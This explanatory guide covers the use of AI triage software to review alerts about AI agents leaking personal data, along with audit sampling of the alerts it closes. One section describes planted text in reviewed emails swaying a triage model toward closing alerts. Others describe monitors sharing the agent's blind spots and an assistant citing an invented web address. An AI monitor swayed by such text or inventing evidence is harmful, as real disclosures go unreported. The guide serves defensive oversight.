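The main test covers a single attack scenario, and 220 of its 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of scanning. Two detection rules for web-server errors also accounted for 220 of the attack alerts, and no harmless alert in the sample had triggered either rule. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false escalations, slightly better than AIDA. The real alerts were therefore unusually easy to separate from the false ones, though nobody could have known in advance that these two rules would do it, and on another network they might fire constantly on harmless traffic. AIDA missed all three alerts about a rarer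 kind of scanning and one of the two about an intruder gaining extra privileges.

The researchers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario. In a second scenario, AIDA missed one of about 20 real alerts among 337. The Strategist had searched too narrowly and found only the original alert, and the other two models accepted that as enough. Results also varied widely with the choice of model. With five open-weight models, AIDA caught from 9% to 100% of the attack alerts, and a small model did better overall than two much larger ones.

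These are also security alerts, and attacks usually leave clearer traces than disclosures do. AIDA's rule for closing an alert would still make sense for disclosures, since the software would have to find evidence that the contractor was entitled to the file. The rule would work only if somebody had recorded that entitlement where the software could find it.

### When the criteria change

Suppose the example company switches to a new payroll firm in March, but its triage software keeps the exception for payslips sent to the old firm. That exception used to remove 300 false alerts a day. Now that the old firm's contract has ended, it closes a real alert whenever an agent sends a payslip to the old address.

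In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) measured this kind of drift on alerts from a large company's security operations center. For each of four alert types, their system rewrote its triage instructions until it caught every real threat in a set of 100 past alerts, while closing as many harmless ones as it could. They then tested the instructions on 150 later alerts of the same type.

For three types, the system still caught every threat. For the fourth, which concerned suspicious programs running on computers, it caught only 80.7% of the later threats, though that was the best result of the four methods compared on that type.

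On alerts about access to stored login credentials, the system caught all 19 later threats but escalated so many harmless alerts that its accuracy fell from 90.7% to 53.7%. Nearly 88% of the later harmless alerts came from programs that had not appeared in the earlier data, such as newly installed security software. The system correctly closed 87.5% of the alerts about familiar programs but only 47.4% of those about new ones.

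A company would notice the second problem quickly because its analysts' queue would grow, but the first leaves the queue unchanged or even shortens it. Chen and colleagues therefore suspect that the instructions are out of date when accuracy falls more than two standard deviations below its recent average, or when a sample of closed alerts contains even one real threat. Only the sample would reveal the payslips, since analysts never see the alerts that the exception closes. A simpler precaution is to give every exception the same end date as the contract behind it.

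When either sign appears, Chen and colleagues rebuild the instructions using only recent alerts, because old decisions can be misleading even if they were right at the time. The example company would not want its software to learn from last year's payslips.

### When the reviewer shares the agent's blind spots

A company may well use the same language model for its office agent and its triage software. If that model tends to overlook the second tab of a spreadsheet, the agent could send a file with sick-leave records on that tab, and the triage software would probably miss them too.

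Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models accept the same false statement. If the models wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false statements, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

**both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))**

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap that occurs because the same statements are difficult for both models. Suppose each model is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors were unrelated (ρ = 0), both would be wrong in 1% of cases. With a correlation of 0.36, both would be wrong in 4.2%.

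Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false statements. In one of their tests, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. In this example, that difference would lower the shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving the reviewer's error rate within the same family would lower them further, to about 2.9%. The measured benefit of mixing families was also small. Pairs within a family accepted the same false statement 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for mixed pairs, and under another way of reading the models' judgements, mixed pairs did so slightly more often. A company should therefore choose the more accurate reviewer, even if it comes from the same developer as the agent.

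Better models won't necessarily fix automated triage. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. After an upgrade, the agent may make fewer mistakes, but the model reviewing it may catch a smaller share of them.

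Changing how a model investigates may help more than switching to a different model family. Tsegai and colleagues tested five methods, all using GPT-4.1, on 225 attack alerts. The best single method caught only 134, but 199 were caught by at least one of the five. All five missed the other 26, more than the nine or so expected if their misses had been unrelated.

If the agent and the reviewing model make the same mistake, comparing their answers won't reveal it. Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking both models about a statement and its opposite, such as "the contractor may receive absence records" and "the contractor may not receive absence records". If both models accept both statements, they share at least one mistake, which a tester can detect without knowing the right answer. But two models that accept only the first statement will pass, even if it is false. A more direct test is to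 collect disclosures that the company's agent has made and count how many the reviewing model closes.

### When the reviewed text sways the verdict

Triage software has to read the emails and files it judges, including some written by outsiders, and that text can mislead it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmless example from a university SOC, where the researchers built an AI assistant that investigates alerts and drafts reports. One alert concerned a computer that had contacted an ordinary website for looking up internet addresses. As background, the alert linked to a page about a malicious program that uses such websites. Nothing connected that program to the computer, but the assistant reported that the program was on it and called the alert malicious.

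In that case, stray text produced a false alarm. Text can also push a verdict towards closing the alert, and someone could write it for that purpose. Chen and colleagues exclude deliberate manipulation from their study, so their results don't show how well their system would resist it.

A verdict may be unreliable if it depends on a claim in the reviewed text that no search has confirmed. If an email says that the recipient is an approved auditor, the software should have found the auditor in the company's own records. The company can also rerun a case without the suspect passage to see whether the verdict changes. Banstola and colleagues' assistant once cited a web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and an analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

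### When people accept the verdict unchecked

Many companies rely on an analyst to catch the software's mistakes. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested whether analysts do this in a study at Microsoft that had 167 professional analysts each judge 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. Some analysts saw the verdicts and reasons given by Microsoft's triage agent, and a control group saw neither. Bono deliberately included some wrong verdicts.

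| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it and were wrong | Control group, wrong on the same kind of email |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless email called malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious email called harmless | 46% | 17% |

The agent's false alarms made little difference, but its wrong "not malicious" verdicts nearly tripled the share of malicious emails that analysts missed. Part of the gap may come from the order of the emails, because analysts who saw verdicts reached the wrongly cleared email late in a queue with 19 harmless ones, while the control group saw emails in random order. Bono had also told the analysts who saw verdicts that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct, so it was reasonable for them to give those verdicts some weight.

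Bono concludes that people should not review the emails that the agent clears, since they mostly agree with it. The arithmetic for the example company supports this. At the middle threshold, the software closes about 904 alerts a day, including 4.5 real disclosures. Analysts who reread all the closed alerts with the verdicts in view would spend 226 hours a day and, at Bono's miss rate, find two or three of them. But the study comes from the company that sells the agent, and its results also support a smaller change, hiding the verdict from whoever rechecks a closed alert.

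Banstola and colleagues are less worried that analysts will trust the assistant too much. Six experienced analysts used the team's assistant on 108 alerts, and they rewrote some drafts, rejected about a third of the recommended actions and caught an invented detail. However, all seven of their outright reversals changed the verdict from malicious to benign, and on 26 alerts the analyst deleted the assistant's statement that it was uncertain. The analysts may have been right every time, but nobody independently checked the alerts that they and the assistant agreed were benign.

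Experience probably helps people reject wrong advice from AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed an AI system's wrong advice on easy identification tasks about 18% of the time, while cadets at the US Military Academy followed it about 8% of the time.

People also defer to AI on privacy. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024) asked participants to draft replies and then compare them with an agent's. Many preferred the agent's reply, or thought both were fine, even when the agent's revealed more. Their choices raised the rate of harmful disclosure from 15.7% to 55.0%.

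A company can check whether analysts are really reviewing automated closures by comparing how often they overturn closures and escalations. If they reject a third of the escalations but none of the closures, either nearly all the closures are correct or nobody is really reading them. The company can find out which by planting a few incorrect closures and seeing whether analysts catch them.

Many companies have no record of when analysts used AI. Crowley found that 79% of security operations centers use AI tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. In the 43% that use AI without a defined workflow, an analyst may paste an alert into a chatbot and copy out the answer, and the case file will look like the analyst's own work. Crowley writes that the biggest AI risk is an analyst who trusts a bad tool, rather than the tool itself.

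Practitioners do notice mistakes. In a separate SANS Institute survey of 536 practitioners (2026), 63% reported significant shortcomings in AI for detecting and responding to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. Two-thirds said AI guidance had misled them at least once, according to Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises so do the risks*. Use of the tools also grew over that year, so the increase doesn't show that the tools got worse.

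### When the log doesn't show the relationship

A payroll clerk is allowed to receive a colleague's salary details to run the payroll, but not in a summary of last week's meetings. Both emails would go to the same address, and their log entries might differ only in the subject line.

Privacy researchers judge such cases by contextual integrity, a theory that a disclosure is proper if it fits the expectations of the setting in which people shared the information. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) lists five things a reviewer needs to know to judge a disclosure: the sender, the recipient, the person the data is about, the type of information and the conditions for sharing it. An agent's log usually contains the sender and recipient, and software can often work out whom the data is about and what type it is from the file. The conditions may exist only in a contract or a conversation. *A Generative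 Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) treats cases like the clerk's as a separate category, in which the recipient has a legitimate role elsewhere but not in the current exchange.

Software that judges one message at a time can also miss what the recipient already knows. Wu, Delattre and Cao (2026), in *Judging Before Propagation*, give the example of an agent that sends the details of medical appointments to a scheduling service. That may be acceptable by itself, but the service could combine the details with earlier data, infer a diagnosis and pass it on to another agent. Their system tracks what each recipient has received and where the data will go next. In 144 invented cases, it cut unauthorised disclosures by 86% to 94% compared with a system that considered only the recipient's history. Each case came with a complete plan of which agent would pass work to which, but a company investigating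 an alert would often have to reconstruct that plan.

Even when people have the full story, they disagree about what counts as a leak. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) had 599 people judge messages that agents had written in invented situations. Two people judging the same message agreed 78.4% of the time on whether it leaked sensitive information. Software that matches one reviewer's decisions 80% of the time may therefore be about as good as a second reviewer. A vendor's claim of 99% accuracy on such cases should raise the question of who decided the right answers. Severity scores are even less consistent. In *Capable but Careless* (2026), a rule-based judge and a language model gave different severity scores in 57.9% of 1,755 cases, largely because the rules rated every leak as a 4 or 5 out of 5.

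Tamber and colleagues found that a language model judged messages more reliably when it could read people's verdicts and explanations for other replies to the same request. A company could similarly try giving its triage software reviewers' notes on earlier cases with the same recipient.

Alerts that the software marks as uncertain can show which facts it is missing. Banstola and colleagues' assistant marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of the 26 were caused by one service, which lets people reach a private computer over the internet. The analysts knew that students at the university often use it, but that fact wasn't in any system the assistant could search. When analysts keep resolving the same kind of uncertain alert in the same way, somebody should write down what they know. It is more worrying when the software confidently closes an alert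 and gives only the recipient's name as the reason, because this suggests that it never checked the conditions.

### The personal data that triage collects

To judge the rota, the triage software has to read the second tab, which contains forty people's sick leave records. If it copies the tab into the case file as evidence, the company has another copy of the records, which more people may be able to open. Because 92% of alerts at the example company are false, most of the personal data the software reads would belong to people whose data was never exposed.

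The features that make automated triage easier to verify also make it store more information about people. Banstola and colleagues' assistant traced network addresses to devices and devices to their owners, took screenshots of what it found, and kept every message, search and raw result. These records let analysts check its work, and analysts used the assistant far more after the researchers added the screenshots.

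The researchers limited the risk by running the models on the university's own hardware, restricting the assistant to read-only searches and withholding the logs from the SOC's managers. Chen and colleagues also used only models that a company can run itself, because the alert data could not leave the company. A company that sends alerts to an outside model needs a contract covering that data. It should also check what its triage software sends to outside search tools, because a search for an employee's name and diagnosis would itself be an agent disclosure.

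Storage is harder to resolve. AIDA's ledger keeps every entry permanently, which is useful if a regulator asks why the company closed an alert. But the GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it. For most closed alerts, the ledger could link to the original file and describe its contents without names or illnesses. For example, an entry could record that the second tab listed forty employees' absences and the reasons for them. If the company later deletes the file, reviewers can no longer check the verdict against it, so the company has to decide how long closed cases should stay open to review before it sets the deletion date.

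## Checking the alerts that automation closed

At the middle threshold, the example company's software closes about 904 alerts a day, and about 4.5 of them are real disclosures. A real company wouldn't know the second number, but can estimate it by having a person, here called the auditor, judge an audit sample.

Lawyers already do this kind of check in US lawsuits. Companies use search terms or software to discard most of their files as irrelevant, and the other side may want proof that nothing important was discarded. The law firm Sidley describes a patent case about neck-worn fans in which an agreed order required the plaintiff to review a random sample of what it had discarded. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* (2018) covers a court opinion that applied the same test to an ordinary keyword search.

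### Drawing and judging the sample

Every alert the software closed needs a chance of being selected for audit, including those it closed at night or merged as duplicates. The auditor then judges each selected alert without seeing the software's verdict, score or reasons, because wrong verdicts misled many of the analysts in Bono's study.

Hiding the verdict doesn't help much if the auditor knows that the software closed every alert in the pile. In *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2020) therefore mix discarded documents with ones that reviewers accepted or rejected, so that the expert can't tell which is which.

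The company should also mix in alerts that its analysts closed. Suppose analysts miss 20% of the 85.5 real alerts that reach them each day. About 17 of the roughly 117 alerts they close would then be real, or one in seven, compared with one in 200 of those the software closes. An audit of the software alone would overlook this larger problem. Grossman and Cormack warn that measuring one stage makes a whole review look better than it is. In this example, the software passes 95% of real alerts to analysts, but the company finds only 68% of all disclosures.

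Sometimes the auditor can't judge an alert because somebody has deleted the file. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on sampling in financial audits, says that auditors testing a company's controls should usually count an item they can't check as a failure. The example company should do the same, because otherwise deleting files would improve its results.

### The rule of three

Suppose the auditor checks *n* closed alerts and finds no real disclosure. If a share *p* of all closed alerts are real, the chance that one random alert is harmless is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* are harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that would still produce this result 5% of the time satisfies:

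**(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

***p* ≈ 3/*n***

With no misses in 600 alerts, the company can be 95% confident that at most 0.5% of its closures are wrong. Doctors have used this rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who might otherwise assume an operation is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. Financial auditors use the same arithmetic. Under the PCAOB standard, no failures in 60 items can support the conclusion that the true failure rate is below 5%.

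The result is an upper limit, not a best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such limits as a precaution in later calculations may backfire. If the company checked 300 closures and found no disclosures, the limit would be 1%, or nine disclosures a day. A manager who hired enough investigators to handle nine a day might be hiring for disclosures that don't occur.

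Some calculators give a higher limit than the rule of three. For no finds in 1,600 documents, the rule of three gives 0.19%, while Grossman and Cormack give 0.23%. Their figure comes from a two-sided 95% interval, which gives 97.5% confidence when the count is zero, as GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* explains.

The same equation gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss:

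***n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)**

That is 59 checks if 5% of closures are wrong, 598 if 0.5% are, and 2,995 if 0.1% are. These numbers hardly depend on how many alerts were closed, unless the sample is a large share of them, so a fixed percentage is a poor way to set the sample size. Tevet (2025), in *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC*, writes that the vendor's analysts check a random 5% of all alerts. At the example company, 5% would be 45 closures a day, and reaching 600 would take two weeks. A company a tenth of its size would need more than four months.

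Some security companies use much smaller samples. Expel's *How to measure SOC quality* describes checking 20 of about 500 daily alerts and accepting up to four defects. The defects Expel counts may well include faults less serious than a missed attack. But at the example company, a daily sample of 20 would include a wrong closure only about one day in ten.

### What 600 checks cost and find

At 15 minutes each, 600 checks take 150 hours. That would occupy 25 analysts for a day, or four analysts for a week if they shared about 86 checks a day. Including the eight who handle triage, the company would then need 12 analysts on duty instead of 46.

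Medical laboratories already carry a similar burden. US rules for cervical smears, published in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal regulations), require laboratories to recheck at least 10% of the cases their screeners called negative. At that rate, the example company would recheck 90 closed alerts a day.

In an average week, the auditors would find three of the roughly 32 real disclosures that the software had wrongly closed. The other 29 or so would stay closed, so the audit would measure the software's error rate but help few of the people affected.

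Finding three disclosures in a week's sample of 600 closed alerts gives an estimated rate of 0.5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 1.5%, or between one and 13 disclosures a day. Four weeks with similar results would narrow the range to between two and eight a day, provided nobody changed the software during that time.

The share of closures that are wrong can also mislead. The CDC's *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories* gives the example of a laboratory that finds 20 abnormal smears among 1,000 and misses five among the other 980. Only 0.5% of its negative results are wrong, but it misses 20% of the abnormal smears (five of 25). The example company's software also has 0.5% wrong closures, but it misses only 5% of real alerts because it passes on many more of them. A vendor that reports only the share of wrong closures therefore hasn't shown what share of real alerts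 its software misses. According to the CDC, a miss rate of 5% is about the best that people reading smears can achieve, and a rate above 20% may indicate a problem.

Spreading the checks over a week makes the workload manageable but delays the findings. If the auditors read the whole sample at the end of the week, they will find Monday's disclosures well over 72 hours after the alert. The GDPR's deadline would probably start only when an auditor recognised the disclosure, but the cleaning contractor would have had the sick-leave records all week. Checking 86 alerts a day finds individual cases sooner, though there is still a 28% chance that the first three days' samples contain no misses.

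The smear rules avoid this delay by requiring the laboratory to finish the second look before reporting results. The company could similarly treat closures as provisional until it has reviewed the day's sample.

### Sampling more heavily where mistakes do more harm

Suppose that 150 of the 904 closed alerts involve sensitive data going to an outside recipient, and that these include three of the 4.5 real disclosures. The table shows four ways to divide 86 daily checks. The last column gives the typical error (one standard deviation) in the company's estimate of how many alerts were wrongly closed that week. The true number is about 32.

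| Sensitive and external | All others | Real disclosures found a week | Typical error in the estimate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 | 72 | 3.0 | 17 |
| 40 | 46 | 6.2 | 15 |
| 60 | 26 | 8.8 | 18 |
| 86 | 0 | 12.0 | No estimate possible |

The first row shows what a random draw would produce on average. Moving to 40 and 46 doubles the number of disclosures found and slightly improves the estimate. The company has to weight the results, because each disclosure found in the sensitive group represents about four, and each one found in the other group represents about 16. If it finds none in either group, it shouldn't add the two rule-of-three limits, because the total would be too pessimistic, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out.

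The review in the last row finds the most disclosures, but the company would learn nothing about the other 754 closures. The CDC likewise says that a focused review of smears helps to locate problems, but only a random one can give a laboratory's error rate.

The PCAOB standard tells auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling. Rereading all 150 sensitive closures would take seven analysts and could find three disclosures a day, usually by the day after. That is about as many disclosures per added analyst as switching to the cautious threshold would save.

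### Mistakes in the audit itself

Auditors make mistakes too. If they recognise a share *s* of real disclosures and wrongly call a share *e* of harmless alerts real, the rate they report, *a*, will be *ps* + (1 − *p*)*e*. The company can solve this for the true rate:

***p* = (*a* − *e*) ÷ (*s* − *e*)**

If auditors recognise 80% of real disclosures and never mistake a harmless alert for one, they will find 2.4 a week instead of three, and the company will need about 750 checks instead of 600. Mistaking harmless alerts for disclosures distorts the result more. If auditors do this with only 1% of harmless alerts, they will report six harmless alerts as disclosures along with the 2.4 real ones. The apparent rate will then be 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate.

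A second reader should therefore judge every suspected miss, which is little extra work at about eight a week. The company should mix in a few alerts that the first reader considered harmless, so that the second reader doesn't know what the first decided.

Two readers won't settle every case. Grossman and Cormack report that equally qualified reviewers label the same documents differently about 30% of the time. In medicine, *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* calculates that three average reviewers must agree for a case to be at least 95% certain to be a real adverse event. The company doesn't need that much certainty to phone the contractor.

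Planted test cases measure the auditors' own miss rate with much less work than having second readers recheck the alerts that the first reader called harmless. Rechecking would take as long as the original audit and find almost nothing, because so few of those alerts are real. If the company plants 50 known disclosures in the sample and the auditors recognise 40, *s* is about 80%, with a 95% interval from 66% to 90%.

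The company can test the triage software in the same way. The software should not close any of the planted cases, so 59 of them give a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong closure if it misses 5%. A random sample needs ten times as many. The cases should use invented people and a mailbox the company controls, since sending real records to a real outsider would be a disclosure. The company also has to keep a list of the planted cases so that it doesn't report one to a regulator as a breach.

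Planted cases test only the mistakes that their author thought of. An author who has never considered second tabs won't plant a spreadsheet that has one, but a random sample may include one. The CDC also noted in the 1990s that nobody had yet established whether annual tests could identify people who read smears poorly.

### What to reopen after a miss

Suppose the auditor finds the rota and sees that the software read only the first tab. The company should then search for other closures with the same cause, such as those involving any multi-tab spreadsheet that an agent has sent outside the company since that version of the software went live. If there are 120, reviewing them takes 30 hours.

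The smear rules in the eCFR require something similar. When a laboratory finds a patient with a serious abnormality, it has to re-examine that patient's negative smears from the previous five years, if it still has them. The rules for laboratories also require them to evaluate every patient result since the last acceptable run when a control test fails. Similarly, if the company's software passes its planted cases one Friday and fails them the next, all closures in between are suspect.

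Wirespeed's *AQL How We Do It* describes a stricter policy at a security company, under which one missed escalation in the sample fails the whole batch and people review every detection. At the example company, a sample of 86 would contain a miss on about 35% of days. On those days, analysts would have to read the other 818 closures, which would take about 205 hours, so the policy suits software that almost never misses an escalation.

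Rechecking everything can also turn up few errors. The CDC describes a Rhode Island hospital that rechecked almost 30,000 smears and found that 99.4% of the results were correct. The CDC recommends looking first for a pattern, such as errors by one employee.

The kind of miss matters as well as the number. Grossman and Cormack consider a review deficient if it systematically leaves out an important kind of document, even if its figures are good. Three wrongly closed alerts about medical certificates in one week would be more worrying than three unrelated mistakes, because the software may be closing every alert of that kind.

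### Disclosures that raised no alert

The example company's monitor fails to flag another 10 disclosures a day, and these can't appear in a sample of closed alerts of any size. Financial auditors have the same problem with unrecorded debts, and the PCAOB standard suggests looking where the missing items would show up, such as in later payments.

The company could check unflagged actions at random, but this would take a lot of reviewers' time. With 10 disclosures among about 98,900 actions, it would have to check nearly 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one disclosure. At 15 minutes each, the checks would take 7,400 hours. The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)*, a set of guidelines for litigation, states that when relevant documents are extremely rare, there may be no manageable sample that gives a useful answer.

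Checking a narrower set of actions could work. Suppose 2,000 of the unflagged actions each day are emails with attachments to recipients the agent has never written to, and that these include five of the 10 disclosures. About 1,200 checks would then be enough, or 40 a day for a month, which two analysts could do.

Complaints and reports from recipients take less effort to collect and can reveal disclosures that nobody thought to look for. The company could add a line to its agents' emails asking anyone who receives a message by mistake to report it to a monitored address. For each report, an investigator should establish whether the monitor flagged the message and, if so, who or what closed the alert. If 20 reports come in and the monitor had flagged only 12 of those messages, its detection rate is probably well below 90%. This estimate is rough because people are more likely to report obvious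 mistakes, and many won't report anything. Laboratories make a similar comparison when they check smear results against later tissue samples, as federal regulations require (eCFR).

### What to log

For each alert the software closes, the company should record the time, the software's version and instructions, the score and the threshold. It should also record which systems the software searched, including those where it found nothing, and a reason as specific as an analyst should give.

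The company should keep a separate record of the audit. Grossman and Cormack list every sampled document with the group it came from and the expert's decision. The company should also record how it drew the sample, the second reader's decision, any planted cases and which alerts it reopened. Any disclosure the auditors find also goes into the breach record that the GDPR requires.

If somebody complains about a disclosure that the software dismissed, the company can show how often the software was making such mistakes at the time and what limit the company had set on them.

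### When the software should lose the power to close

The company has to set its limit before it sees the results, or managers with a long queue will be tempted to explain away a bad week. The US rules for people who read smears, in the eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty*, show how a limit can work in steps. Each reader takes a 10-slide test every year and needs 90% to pass. After a second failure, the laboratory has to re-examine every slide that person reads until they pass a longer test. After a third, they must stop reading slides until they have had at least 35 hours of training and passed again.

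The example company could audit a simple random sample of 600 closed alerts a week and suspend automatic closing if the auditors confirm seven or more misses. The table shows how often that would happen, assuming the auditors recognise every real disclosure.

| Closures that are wrong | Wrong closures a day | Chance of suspension in a given week |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 4.5 | 3% |
| 1% | 9 | 39% |
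| 2% | 18 | 95% |

Software working as expected would be suspended by chance about once every 30 weeks. If its error rate doubled, the audit would probably detect the change within two weeks, and would detect it within four weeks 86% of the time.

A failed test with planted cases should lead to suspension whatever the count. So should a new model or new instructions, because the earlier samples came from software that the company no longer uses. A missed audit should also lead to suspension, just as a reader under the smear rules fails a retest by missing it without an excuse.

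Suspending all automatic closing would return 904 alerts a day to the analysts and require 38 more people. A company that doesn't have them will be reluctant to apply its own rule. Suspending automatic closing only for the type of alert that went wrong is more realistic. For the 150 sensitive alerts, that would require seven more analysts, and the company should plan in advance where to find them.

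During the suspension, the software can still mark the alerts it would have closed, while people decide whether to close them. The company can let the software close alerts again once a new sample of 600 marked alerts contains fewer than seven real disclosures and the software has passed a new set of planted cases. The manager responsible for keeping the queue short shouldn't make that decision.
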